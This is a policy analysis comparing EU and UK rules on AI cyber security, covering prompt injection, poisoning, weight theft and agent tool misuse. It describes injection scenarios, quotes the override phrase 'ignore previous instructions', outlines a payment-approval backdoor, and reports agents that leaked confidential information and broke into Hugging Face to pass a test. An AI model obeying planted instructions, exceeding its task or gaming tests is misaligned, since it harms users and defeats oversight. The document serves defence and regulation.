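| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, for example medical devices or machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

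The National Law Review reports the first change, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) reports the second. A company that today launches a recruitment tool vulnerable to prompt injection therefore has more than a year before Article 15(5) applies to the tool, although other laws, such as data protection law, already apply.

### How well the defences hold

David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely. He discusses three main types of defence: software that detects injections, training that teaches models to put instructions above data, and markers that show a model which text is data. He thinks all three impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. They can make attacks harder, and he recommends using some of them, but he warns against any product that claims to stop injection altogether.

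He is especially sceptical of filters that block known phrases. A company can quickly block "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can express the same idea in endless other ways, such as writing it in another language or presenting it as a note from the IT department.

His argument rests on how language models work rather than on measured success rates, and he says only that there is "a good chance" that injection will never be properly mitigated. A defence that works on almost all ordinary text may still fail on text that an attacker has carefully designed to defeat it. So although models learned to tell French from English almost perfectly without anyone building in that distinction, they may not learn to tell orders from data as well, because attackers deliberately disguise orders as data.

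Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a developer stops 99% of attempts, someone who can send a hundred different emails to the same assistant will probably still get through. This estimate assumes that the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't be in practice. Repeating a failed message may achieve little, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than the estimate. David C expects attackers to need some practice, which gives defenders a chance to notice them.

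A success rate therefore means little without the test conditions. If a developer tests its defences against a fixed list of known attacks, a good score may show only that the model was trained on that list. A better test uses adaptive attackers, who know the defence and keep changing their approach until something works. Appendix 3.3 doesn't mention adaptive attackers, but its requirement for state-of-the-art techniques is hard to satisfy without them. The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attackers get and which tools the model can use.

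Products from leading developers are vulnerable to prompt injection. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a November 2025 report in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's agent Antigravity to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out. This case shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and better habits spread only after a decade of breaches. Programmers had a reliable remedy for SQL injection. If prompt injection has none, a similar wave of breaches could last longer.

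### Requiring a fix that doesn't exist

A rule that simply told developers to prevent prompt injection would be a bad one. If David C is right that nobody can do this, every signatory would break the rule, and the AI Office would have to ignore the breaches or punish companies for failures they couldn't avoid. Some companies would probably install a phrase filter and claim they had solved the problem.

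The EU texts mostly don't demand perfect protection. Measure 5.1 requires "sufficiently robust" mitigations. Article 15(5) requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks where appropriate, and all but the first of these remain possible after prevention has failed. For example, a recruitment company can't guarantee that its model will ignore every hidden sentence in a CV, but it can compare the text its software extracts with the text visible on the page and have a person check any CV where the two differ.

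A code can also restrict a product that nobody knows how to secure. Measure 4.2 lets signatories proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict it, withdraw it or add better mitigations. David C similarly concludes that an individual system may not be a good use for a language model if the risk is still too high after every reasonable precaution. This principle is more useful than a duty to find a fix, but the EU Code applies it only to systemic risks.

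For smaller risks, a code could start by requiring better information. Measure 7.3 already makes signatories describe the limitations of their safety mitigations to the AI Office. The travel agency that builds a booking agent needs this information at least as much as the Office does. Providers of general-purpose models must help such companies understand what a model can and can't do, but Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty so underspecified that a provider can meet it with general caveats. The EU Code could require signatories to tell customers how often injections succeeded after one, ten and a hundred attempts by adaptive attackers, and which tools the model had during the tests. This information would let the agency compare models before choosing one, and would reveal little about how to carry out an attack.

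A fixed pass mark would work less well. An attack success rate of 1% might be tolerable in an assistant that only summarises news articles, but not in one that makes payments. The developer of the underlying model often doesn't know which kind its customers will build. Developers would also have a reason to choose easy tests, unless an independent evaluator ran them.

The other sensible requirement is to plan for successful attacks. David C prioritises safeguards outside the model, meaning ordinary software that limits what the system can do, regardless of the model's output. He also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since a series of failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. Many signatories sell their own assistants and agents, and Measure 3.5 already requires them to monitor their models in those products, so adding injection attempts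 to that monitoring would be a small change. For the travel agency's booking agent, the EU Code could require the signatory to supply detection tools and test results, but it couldn't make the agency use them.

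## The UK code and the ETSI standard on securing AI systems

The UK Code has no threshold for computing power or systemic risk, so it covers almost any organisation that creates, adapts or runs an AI system. If a travel agency runs a booking agent on another company's model, the Code applies to both companies. The main exceptions are academics who build systems purely for research and vendors that only resell other companies' models.

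The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives four reasons why AI needs more than the usual rules for software: data poisoning, "model obfuscation", indirect prompt injection and differences in data management. It doesn't explain model obfuscation, which probably means the difficulty of seeing why a model produces a particular output. An engineer can read an ordinary spam filter's rules line by line, but can't find a planted flaw by reading billions of weights.

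The European standard that followed, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), repeats the Code's provisions almost word for word under different numbers. Provision 3.1 of the Code, for example, became 5.1.3-1. The numbers below are the UK Code's, but each point applies to both texts unless only one is named.

### Three roles and thirteen principles

Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy one in their own infrastructure or for a client. Data custodians keep the data accurate and control who may use it. One organisation can have several roles. The travel agency is a system operator when it runs the booking agent and a data custodian for its customers' records. It is also a developer if it adapts the system by writing the agent's instructions and connecting the agent to airline databases.

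The 13 principles are ordered by the stages of a system's life cycle. Principles 1 to 4 cover design, 5 to 9 development, 10 deployment, 11 and 12 maintenance, and 13 disposal. The principles contain 72 provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Anyone who claims to follow the Code must at least meet every requirement.

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 only make recommendations. The recommendations are concentrated in testing and monitoring. Developers shall test every model they release as part of a security assessment (9.1), and operators shall test the system before deployment (9.2). But using independent testers is only recommended (9.2.1), as is passing the developer's results to the operator (9.3). Operators shall log what the system and its users do (12.1), but analysing the logs is only recommended (12.2).

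| Threat | Provisions that name it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None; only the introduction | None |
| Data poisoning | 3.1 (threat modelling), 8.2.1 (records of data sources), 12.2 (analysis of logs) | Should |
| | 6.2 (limits on access), 8.2 (documentation of public data) | Shall |
| Copying a model through its answers ("reverse engineering") | 6.2 (limits on access) | Shall |
| | 9.4 (evaluation of outputs) | Should |
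| Theft of weights | 5.4.2 (protection of confidential weights), without the word "theft" | Shall |

### Prompt injection without a provision of its own

techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology industry's trade association, lists indirect prompt injection among the threats that the standard tackles. The standard does so only through general provisions. Even the examples of AI-specific attacks in Provision 3.1, which organisations should consider when they model threats, leave it out. They are data poisoning and two attacks that reveal information about training data.

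Provision 2.2, the most useful of the general provisions, requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The glossary defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which clearly covers an email with a hidden instruction to forward invoices. Unlike the EU Code, Provision 2.2 isn't limited to systemic risks, so it applies even when an attack compromises only one mailbox.

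Preventing every injection may be impossible, but the provision also requires systems to withstand their own failure. It can therefore sensibly be read as requiring developers and operators to limit the harm from a successful injection. Provision 2.6, which restricts a system's permissions, serves the same purpose.

Provision 5.4.1 requires "checks and sanitisation" of data and inputs, and the glossary's definition of sanitisation includes removing malicious content. However, the duty applies "when designing the model" and when developers revise it. It doesn't clearly apply to an email that reaches an AI assistant months after deployment.

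Provision 3.2 fits prompt injection best, although it doesn't mention it. It requires developers to tell system operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell end-users. The model company would have to warn the travel agency that web pages can hijack the booking agent, and the agency would have to warn its customers. The provision recommends, but doesn't require, that the warning describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it, so a developer could comply with one vague sentence in its documentation. Even so, the EU Code has no comparable duty to warn the agency's customers.

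The most specific material on prompt injection is in the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned. The guide lists prompt injection as a common threat and defines it as using prompts to make a model produce unintended or harmful outputs, which includes jailbreaks. Its author, Sotiropoulos, co-leads the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a well-known list of security risks for language models. The guide offers only examples, and organisations may meet the code's provisions in other ways.

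### Poisoned data and borrowed models

The Code covers data poisoning in much more detail. Developers who train on public data shall document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it (8.2). The records should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection (8.2.1).

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on public repositories in spring. In November, researchers report that someone planted flawed code in one repository between 3 and 5 March. If the developer followed 8.2.1, it can look up the repository, see that it collected the files on 4 March and work out which of its models were trained on them. A developer that recorded only "public code, first quarter" would have to search its training data for the flaw, if it still had the data.

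Records don't remove the flaw, so the developer may still have to retrain the model, and customers may have to return to an older version in the meantime. Provision 5.3.1 recommends, but doesn't require, that operators be able to restore "a known good state". The records are also useless if nobody reports the attack, and DSIT concedes that discovery will probably come after training, "if at all". The checks in Provision 5.4.1 are a first line of defence, much like the EU Code's search for tampering. The EU Code's security controls don't include the records, so the UK Code is better prepared for poison that the search misses.

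An attacker can also poison a model after its release if the model learns from its users. For example, a thousand fake accounts could give high ratings to wrong answers. Provision 6.2 requires controls on attacks through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model. It gives the example of limiting how quickly each user can send requests, so that attackers can't "rapidly poison a model". Because this limit applies to each user separately, it does much less to slow an attack spread across a thousand accounts.

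Most companies don't train their own models, so poison is more likely to reach them inside somebody else's. One of Sotiropoulos's scenarios is a mid-sized software company that takes an openly available model and trains it further to detect fraudulent payments. Several provisions apply to that company:

- It shall assess the security risks of the outside component, including those specific to AI (2.4).
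- If the model is poorly documented or secured, it shall be able to justify the choice in writing (7.2), carry out a risk assessment and put mitigating controls in place (7.2.1).
- It shall run evaluations on the released model again and not rely on the original results (7.3).

Provision 8.1.2 requires the model's developer to publish cryptographic hashes for components it makes available to others. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. If an attacker replaced the fraud model on a download site with an altered copy, the company would notice the switch when the copy's hash didn't match the published one. The check fails if the attacker can also change the published hash. It also can't detect poisoning that happened before the developer computed the hash.

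Fresh evaluations may not reveal a backdoor either. If someone trained the model to approve any payment whose reference contains a certain word, the model could still score perfectly on a test set that doesn't contain that word. The provisions help the company trace a bad component and make it harder for anyone to replace a good one, but the company must still largely trust the original developer.

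### What "proportionate" means for weights

Under Provision 5.4.2, the Code's only explicit rule on weights, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where the weights could be confidential. Other provisions add general duties that are far less specific than the EU Code's controls.

| | UK Code and ETSI standard | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where the weights are | Inventory of all assets (5.1) | Registry of every device and location that stores weights |
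| Access | Evaluate access controls and identify appropriate measures (6.1) | Explicit authorisation, multi-factor authentication, reviews every six months |
| Encryption | Not mentioned | At least 256-bit, with keys on a secure chip |
| Weights in use | Not mentioned | Confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Insiders | Not mentioned | Background checks, training, sandboxes for models |
| Attackers to withstand | Left to each organisation's threat analysis | At least a skilled, well-funded criminal team, and insiders |

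Taken literally, Provision 6.1 only requires organisations to identify appropriate measures, not to implement them. Provision 5.2 does require processes and tools to secure assets, although it doesn't specify any.

This vagueness is justified, because a single text can cover both OpenAI and users of open models only if the strength of protection depends on the circumstances. Sotiropoulos's scenarios include a rural development organisation that uses an open model to advise farmers on pests. Anyone can download that model, so it would be absurd to require the organisation to encrypt the weights and keep the keys on a special chip.

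If a model is worth billions to a thief, "proportionate" protection could in principle require OpenAI to take most of the measures the EU Code lists, and perhaps more. The duty also lasts as long as the weights are confidential, whereas the EU Code's duties end once a more capable model is freely available.

The weakness is that system operators judge for themselves which controls are proportionate. Under Provision 3.1.3, they weigh several considerations, including cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A laboratory that runs its own model is a system operator as well as a developer. It might expect a theft to cost it £500 million in lost sales, while a thief who removed the safeguards could do £5 billion of damage to others. A decision based on the company's own risk tolerance can leave out the damage to others. Commitment 6 of the EU Code covers systemic risk, so that damage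 matters there.

Sotiropoulos's guide reinforces this commercial view of theft. It classes model theft among "privacy attacks" and treats the misuse of models as out of scope, so a laboratory could follow it closely without considering what a thief might do with its model. The guide does note that good security also makes misuse harder.

The baseline is, however, clearer than the EU Code on unauthorised distillation. Sotiropoulos lists it among the common threats as "model extraction". Provision 6.2 requires controls against attacks through the API, for example limits that make a model harder to "reverse engineer". Under provision 9.4, developers should also check that outputs don't let users work out "non-public aspects of the model". The hidden reasoning that OpenAI accuses Moonshot's associates of extracting would fit that phrase well.

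A baseline can also improve security at a laboratory's suppliers. Developers and operators that use an outside provider shall carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the UK Code (2.7). A small labelling company that receives unreleased data from a laboratory will never sign the EU Code, but it could reasonably follow the UK one.

### What critics wanted changed

DSIT consulted on a draft between May and August 2024 and received 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. At least 83% supported each of the draft's 12 principles.

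Only 45% of respondents thought the text gave enough detail to improve security, while 32% thought it didn't and 23% didn't know. The government described the 45% as a majority, although it was less than half. Even among respondents who answered yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail. In response, the government commissioned Sotiropoulos's guide, which provides more detail but which nobody has to follow. It refused to add sub-provisions to the Code because it didn't want the Code to be prescriptive.

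Some changes weakened the Code. The draft had four provisions on security testing. Some respondents called them too prescriptive and pointed out that red teaming (testing by simulated attack) had no agreed international framework. DSIT cut the provisions back to the present 9.2 and 9.2.1. This leaves the Code weaker against prompt injection, which calls for tests by skilled attackers. DSIT could have required such tests without prescribing a method.

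Other changes made the Code stronger. DSIT added Provision 5.4.2 on weights and Principle 13 on disposal. It also turned some recommendations into requirements, including the one to publish hashes. DSIT says it did the same for continuous monitoring of infrastructure in Provision 3.4, but both the published Code and the ETSI standard still use "should" there.

A minority wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory, and a few respondents proposed a certification scheme. DSIT replied that most respondents supported its approach, and that it was talking to certification companies about the future standard. That support is a weak argument against binding rules because most responses came from organisations, many of them trade bodies whose members would have to follow the rules.

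Cost is a better argument against the code. Of the 65 organisations that answered the question, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects, though very few gave figures. The government thinks the benefits outweigh the costs, but it had little data to show this.

Respondents also raised risks specific to frontier AI. DSIT answered that its earlier risk assessment covered many of the risks they raised, and that quite a few others were out of scope. The Code does apply to frontier models. The government promised separate, binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful ones, but it has not yet passed such a law.

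### From British code to European standard

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | DSIT publishes the UK Code and implementation guide |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes a technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| May 2025 | ETSI publishes its version of the guide, TR 104 128 |
| September to December 2025 | National standards bodies review the text and vote on it |
| December 2025 | ETSI publishes the European standard, EN 304 223 |
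| 14 January 2026 | ETSI announces the standard |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |

The requirements hardly changed between the UK Code, ETSI's April specification and the final standard. ETSI counted 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles" in the specification, and 72 is also the number of provisions in the Code and the final standard. The changes concern how the text fits with other rules. The specification listed outside documents, such as the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, as "necessary for the application" of the text. In the final standard, they are background reading and aren't required for conformance. The standard also links its roles to those in the AI Act. Developers can be "providers", and system operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system.

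That link has no legal force. A harmonised standard would help a company most under EU law, because companies that follow one are presumed to comply. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted the ETSI text within weeks, but its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation. A recruitment company that follows EN 304 223 will have useful evidence for Article 15 of the AI Act, but it can't expect a regulator to presume compliance.

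Hall, writing for DSIT in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, says the standard turns principles into "clear, testable requirements". This is true of some provisions, such as those an auditor can check by seeing whether a company has published hashes or keeps an inventory. But two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a laboratory's protections for its weights are "proportionate", or whether a system can "withstand" attacks.

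ETSI plans a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to test for conformity. The standard refers to it as if it already existed, but techUK described it as still in development in January 2026. Sotiropoulos left conformity testing out of his guide because standards bodies handle it separately. Later in January, ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008, a method for continuous, automated assessment, but it applies to AI systems in general and doesn't test these 72 provisions. EN 304 223 appears to have no certificate yet, so a company's claim to follow it is usually only the company's own opinion.

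DSIT promised to align the UK Code with the ETSI standard, and techUK expected this to happen "soon". As of May 2026, the page for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) showed no updates since publication. The delay matters little while the two texts remain so similar.

ETSI (2026) announced that its next document, TR 104 159, will apply the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. According to the announcement, the report will focus on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, although it would also be an obvious place for detailed rules on prompt injection.

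## Agents and the misuse of tools

A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have sent the email or made the payment, usually through its user's account.

The company that builds an agent gives the model a list of tools, such as "search files" and "send email", with a description of each. To use one, the model writes a short request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives details such as a recipient and an attachment. Ordinary software reads the request, carries out the action with a stored password or access key, and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request.

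The mail server therefore receives a valid request from a valid account, with nothing to show whether the employee wanted the email sent. The account's permissions also limit the damage. An assistant that can only read email will mostly do harm through misleading summaries, while one that can also search the company's files and send messages can leak those files to anyone.

### Who or what causes the misuse

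If an AI assistant forwards a confidential file to an outsider, an attacker may have planted the instruction in an email, the user may have made the request dishonestly, or the model may have gone beyond its task on its own.

Users' misuse of agents ranges from petty to very serious. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. An improved version that Anthropic tried at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. They also cite a report that hackers, probably backed by the Chinese state, used Claude-based agents for cyber-espionage.

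A model can go beyond its task even when nobody is trying to misuse it. In another of their examples, from 2025, a start-up's agent sent an outsider confidential information about a possible acquisition, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. OpenAI's agents went beyond their task on a much larger scale in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face to pass a test.

The cause matters because a measure that works against one may do nothing against another:

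| Measure | Attacker's injection | User's misuse | Model exceeding its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Helps little, because forwarding a file is an ordinary task | Helps if the request is plainly harmful | Helps little, because nobody made a harmful request |
| Checking who the user is | No help | Helps | No help |
| Asking the user before risky actions | Helps | No help, because the user will agree | Helps |
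| Limiting the agent's permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Limited permissions help in all three cases because they work even if nobody recognises what is happening. Logs can't prevent the first leak, but they can show what caused it. Planted instructions appear in the material the model read, and a dishonest request appears in the user's messages. If the logs contain neither, the model probably exceeded its task.

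### The European Commission's position

Since the AI Act has no separate category for agents, the European Commission applies the rules for models to the model inside an agent and the rules for systems to the agent as a whole. The rules for systems ban harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission says that complying with these bans may require safeguards in an agent's design. Agents that interact with people or generate content must also meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. High-risk agents must meet further requirements, but none of these rules limits what an ordinary agent may do with a mailbox.

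This view is preliminary, and the Commission says the AI Office will consider developing strategies for the risks agents pose "if need be". The AI Office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluating the safety and security of agents, so it may learn more before settling its view.

The Commission is probably right that the existing definitions cover agents. But a definition only determines which rules apply, and those rules may still contain very little about tools.

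### The agent clauses of the EU Code

For models with systemic risk, the Commission points to several clauses of the EU Code as examples of how the rules take account of agents. Most of them don't require any particular safeguard. The last clause in this table is relevant too, although the Commission doesn't cite it:

| Clause | Subject | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring for agents | Example of a mitigation |
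| Appendix 1.3.1, points 5 and 7 | Ability to operate autonomously and to plan far ahead | Possible sources of risk |
| Appendix 1.3.3, points 1, 4 and 12 | Access to tools, level of human oversight, interactions with other AI | Possible sources of risk |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Tests with the tools and set-up expected in use | Requirement |
| Measure 7.6 | Updated Model Report after changes, for example to the model's tools | Requirement, if the change undermines the case that the risk is acceptable |

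Measure 5.1 suggests "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents" but doesn't explain how they would work. Identification could mean a booking agent shows an airline's website which company's model it runs on, so the airline knows whom to contact if the agent misbehaves. A communication protocol could let the airline check whom the agent is acting for. With incident monitoring, the developer might notice that many agents had started making the same strange bookings.

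All of these techniques are optional. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this flexibility because it depends on the provider's own judgement, which invites conflicting interpretations and makes enforcement harder. The techniques would also do little against a planted message, because an agent that identifies itself correctly can still forward the wrong files.

In Appendix 1.3, Samwald and colleagues list autonomy and access to tools as sources of risk that signatories must consider when deciding which systemic risks a model creates. For example, a developer whose model can work alone for a day with a payment account has to consider what could go wrong. If the developer concludes that the danger isn't systemic, the Code requires no safeguard. A developer can't use this reasoning for large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control or the other two risks that every signatory must assess.

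Appendix 1.3.2 adds tendencies that could lead a model to exceed its task. They include misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legally protected interests. This comes close to describing an agent that breaks into a company's servers to find test answers. The signatory has to consider the tendency, but the Code doesn't specify how to contain it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code treats weak human oversight as a source of risk without discussing emergency stops or other ways to control an agent.

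### Testing the tools and reporting changes

Appendix 3.2 is much stronger because it requires signatories to test a model with the tools it is expected to have. They must also consider how people already use similar models. If a developer knows that customers connect a rival's model to their bank accounts, and it can't rule out the same use of its own model, its tests must account for that use.

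The requirement therefore covers products that the signatory doesn't build. But the tests it requires are for systemic risk, and a bad result doesn't automatically lead to limits on the model's tools. A signatory could find that its model follows instructions on a web page to move money, decide that the losses would be too small to be systemic, and release the model unchanged.

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument that the risks are acceptable. Access to additional tools is one example of such grounds. Suppose a developer releases a model in March with a search tool and wants to let it send emails in June. If the new tool materially undermines the developer's argument, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. If customers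 add the tool themselves, the developer must do both within "a reasonable amount of time" after finding out.

A developer could avoid many of these updates by covering a long list of tools in its first report, which would be good if it tested them all. A vague statement that the model is safe with any tool would be much less useful, and the AI Office should reject it. Measure 7.2 gives the Office something to check, because it requires signatories to list the foreseeable conditions under which their argument would fail, which could include the ability to make payments without approval.

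### Permissions and oversight in the UK Code

DSIT doesn't mention agents in the UK Code's provisions, but Provision 2.6 addresses their main danger more directly than anything in the EU Code. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and system operators must ensure that it has only the permissions "required for functionality", a principle security engineers call least privilege. They must also assess the risk of those permissions.

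An assistant that summarises email only needs to read messages, so under Provision 2.6 it shouldn't be able to send them. If the model comes with a payment tool that the product never uses, Provision 3.1.2 requires the developer to manage the extra risk. The ETSI standard has the same rules.

The provision's weak point is the word "functionality", because the company that sells the assistant decides what it is for. If the company advertises an assistant that "takes care of your inbox", sending email becomes necessary, and the provision then requires only a risk assessment. A careful company would still narrow the permission, for example by letting the assistant send messages to colleagues but only draft those to outsiders.

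The UK Code is less demanding on human oversight. Provision 4.1 recommends that developers and operators design systems so that people can oversee them. If a company relies on that oversight to control a risk, Provision 4.3 requires technical measures that make the oversight work. A company that tells its customers "a person approves every payment" therefore has to build and verify an approval step, which it could otherwise leave out.

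Provision 3.1.1 requires organisations to address security risks whenever they add or change a setting. It applies to more changes than Measure 7.6 of the EU Code, which covers only systemic risk. A firm that lets its assistant open one more shared folder must therefore address any security risks this creates, although people outside the firm may not check that it has.

### What guidance for agents can add

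Several bodies have begun to address agents directly. Singapore has published a governance framework for agentic AI, OWASP has a list of risks for agentic applications, and the US standards institute NIST is working on how to secure agents. None of this guidance binds the companies that build or use agents.

In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) say that older lists of AI threats paid less attention to tools. They rated coverage of tools and multiple agents as "partial" in both OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. This is weak evidence, since they work for Cisco, which sells security products, and gave Cisco's own framework full marks in every category.

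Chang and colleagues' description of the threats is more useful than their ratings. Besides planted instructions, they include attackers who impersonate an agent or tamper with its tool calls and the replies. For example, an attacker who controls a calendar service could return a false appointment with an instruction in the notes, which would never pass through the email filter. They suggest defences including sandboxes and "tool mediation", which presumably means putting a check between the model and the tool.

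Much of the practical protection for agents comes down to four measures, and the existing rules cover them unevenly:

| Measure | EU Code | AI Act, high-risk systems only | UK Code and ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Not among its examples | No express rule | Required |
| Agent identity | Example | No express rule | Not mentioned |
| Approval of risky actions | Oversight listed only as a source of risk | People must be able to override or stop the system | Oversight recommended; must work if a company relies on it |
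| Logs | Example of a monitoring method | Required | Required; analysis only recommended |

An agent needs its own identity for least privilege to work well. If an assistant logs in as the employee it works for, it has all her permissions, and the records list her as the sender of any files it sends. If the assistant has its own account, the company can give it access to fewer folders and switch it off without locking her out.

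User approval is harder to get right. If an assistant asks before every action, its user will probably start clicking "yes" without reading, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can destroy an agent's main benefit, its ability to work alone. It makes more sense to ask only before actions that are risky or hard to reverse, such as sending an attachment to an address outside the company.

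The approval screen must also show the real action. If a hijacked model writes the message on the screen, the message may read "Send the meeting notes?" while the model's tool call attaches a folder of contracts. Ordinary software should therefore fill in the recipient and file names directly from the tool call.

Logs need similar care, because investigators can't tell from an entry that reads only "email sent" why an assistant sent it. To reconstruct a leak, they need the text the model read, the tool call it wrote and the permissions it had at the time. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that harm from agents can arise from the combination of a model, its tools and its settings, and that the relevant information can be spread across several companies.

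### The forwarded files

Suppose a signatory to the EU Code supplies a model to a software company, which uses it to build an email assistant. An engineering firm with 200 employees buys the assistant. All three companies do business in both the EU and Britain. The assistant uses a fourth company's tool to search files.

An engineer asks an AI assistant to summarize her new messages. One message contains a hidden instruction to find files marked "confidential" and forward them to an outside address. The assistant uses the engineer's account, which can open 20,000 files, although she needs only about 300 for her work. It finds 40 confidential files and sends them within a minute.

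If the assistant isn't high-risk under the AI Act, the main duties look like this:

| Company | EU Code | AI Act | UK Code, if the company follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model with expected tools; reduce the risk if it is systemic | Explain the model's capabilities and limitations; protect the model itself | Build the model to withstand attacks; pass on threats it can't resolve |
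| Product builder | Nothing | Transparency towards users; AI literacy of staff | Limit permissions; assess the outside model; pass on warnings |
| Engineering firm | Nothing | AI literacy of staff | Limit permissions; test before deployment; log actions |
| Maker of the search tool | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing directly, though its customers must assess risky components |

The model developer should have tested the model with a mailbox, because it knows that customers build assistants like this one. But the loss of one firm's files isn't a systemic risk, so the EU Code doesn't require the developer to prevent it. The developer must keep a description of how its model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of the details, and the clause doesn't require it to ask customers for the rest.

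The developer doesn't have to report a serious breach until it knows about it, and the EU Code can't oblige the engineering firm to tell the developer.

The product builder has the best opportunity to prevent the leak. It chose to let the assistant both search files and send email, and it could have blocked attachments to unknown addresses. Yet the EU Code doesn't apply to it, and the AI Act imposes no security duty on an ordinary email assistant. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when the Act was proposed, that about 85% of AI systems would fall outside its requirements.

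If the model developer had also built the assistant, the EU Code would have required it to monitor its model inside that product. Under the recent amendments, the AI Office would also have supervised both the model and the assistant, whereas national authorities generally supervise a separate builder.

The engineering firm could have given the assistant its own account with access to 300 files, or to none. The UK Code would require the firm to limit these permissions, but the Code is voluntary. Even if the firm complied, it might still lose some files, because if the engineer needs the assistant to send emails and search her project folder, both permissions are "required for functionality".

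### Where nobody has a specific duty

For an ordinary assistant, the EU's AI rules leave several gaps:

- Nobody has to limit the assistant's permissions to what it needs.
- Nobody has to ask the engineer before confidential files leave the company.
- The maker of the search tool has no role under the Act, even if its tool makes the attack much easier.
- Neither the builder nor the engineering firm has to tell the model developer that the attack worked.

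The UK Code fills the first gap and part of the second, but only for companies that adopt it. Data protection law also applies if the files contain personal data, and the firm may have a claim against the builder under their contract. But if the files contain only designs for a new pump and the contract excludes such losses, neither helps much.

The duties change if the assistant is high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, it could be high-risk if the builder fails to exclude high-risk uses consistently. A customer's use could also make it high-risk. If the engineering firm set the assistant to rank job applications, the amended Article 25(2) would treat the firm as the provider of a high-risk system, and the firm itself would owe the security and oversight duties once they apply. The builder would have to help with documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, unless it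 had clearly specified that customers shouldn't adapt the assistant for high-risk uses.

The cause of the leak matters here too. Article 15(5) fits the planted message much better than it would fit an engineer telling the assistant to send the files to her next employer. If the assistant had sent them by mistake, the duty to make systems resilient to errors would be more relevant.

### Whether the AI Act suits agents

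Gardhouse and colleagues, two policy researchers and a law professor, argue that the AI Act applies to agents but suits them badly. The Act assumes that regulators can identify a distinct model or system, that its risks stay fairly stable after release, and that each duty can be assigned to a clearly defined company. An agent's risks depend heavily on its tools, permissions and surroundings, all of which can change after release. Several companies control these factors, and regulators receive most of their information before the product reaches the market.

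The email case strongly supports the point about tools and permissions, because the same model in the same assistant would have been far less dangerous if it couldn't send messages. The AI Act's risk classes depend largely on what a system is for, so they don't distinguish an assistant that only reads email from one that can also give away 20,000 files.

Gardhouse and colleagues concentrate on agents that are high-risk and also run on a model with systemic risk, and they find the duties for such agents inadequate. An ordinary email assistant is in one respect a worse case, because most of those duties don't apply to it.

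A defender of the Act could answer that this is deliberate, because lawmakers wanted to leave low-risk products alone. It would be excessive to put every email assistant through the full high-risk procedure because someone might hide an instruction in a message. But that is a poor argument against a simple duty to limit agents' permissions, which would cost most companies little.

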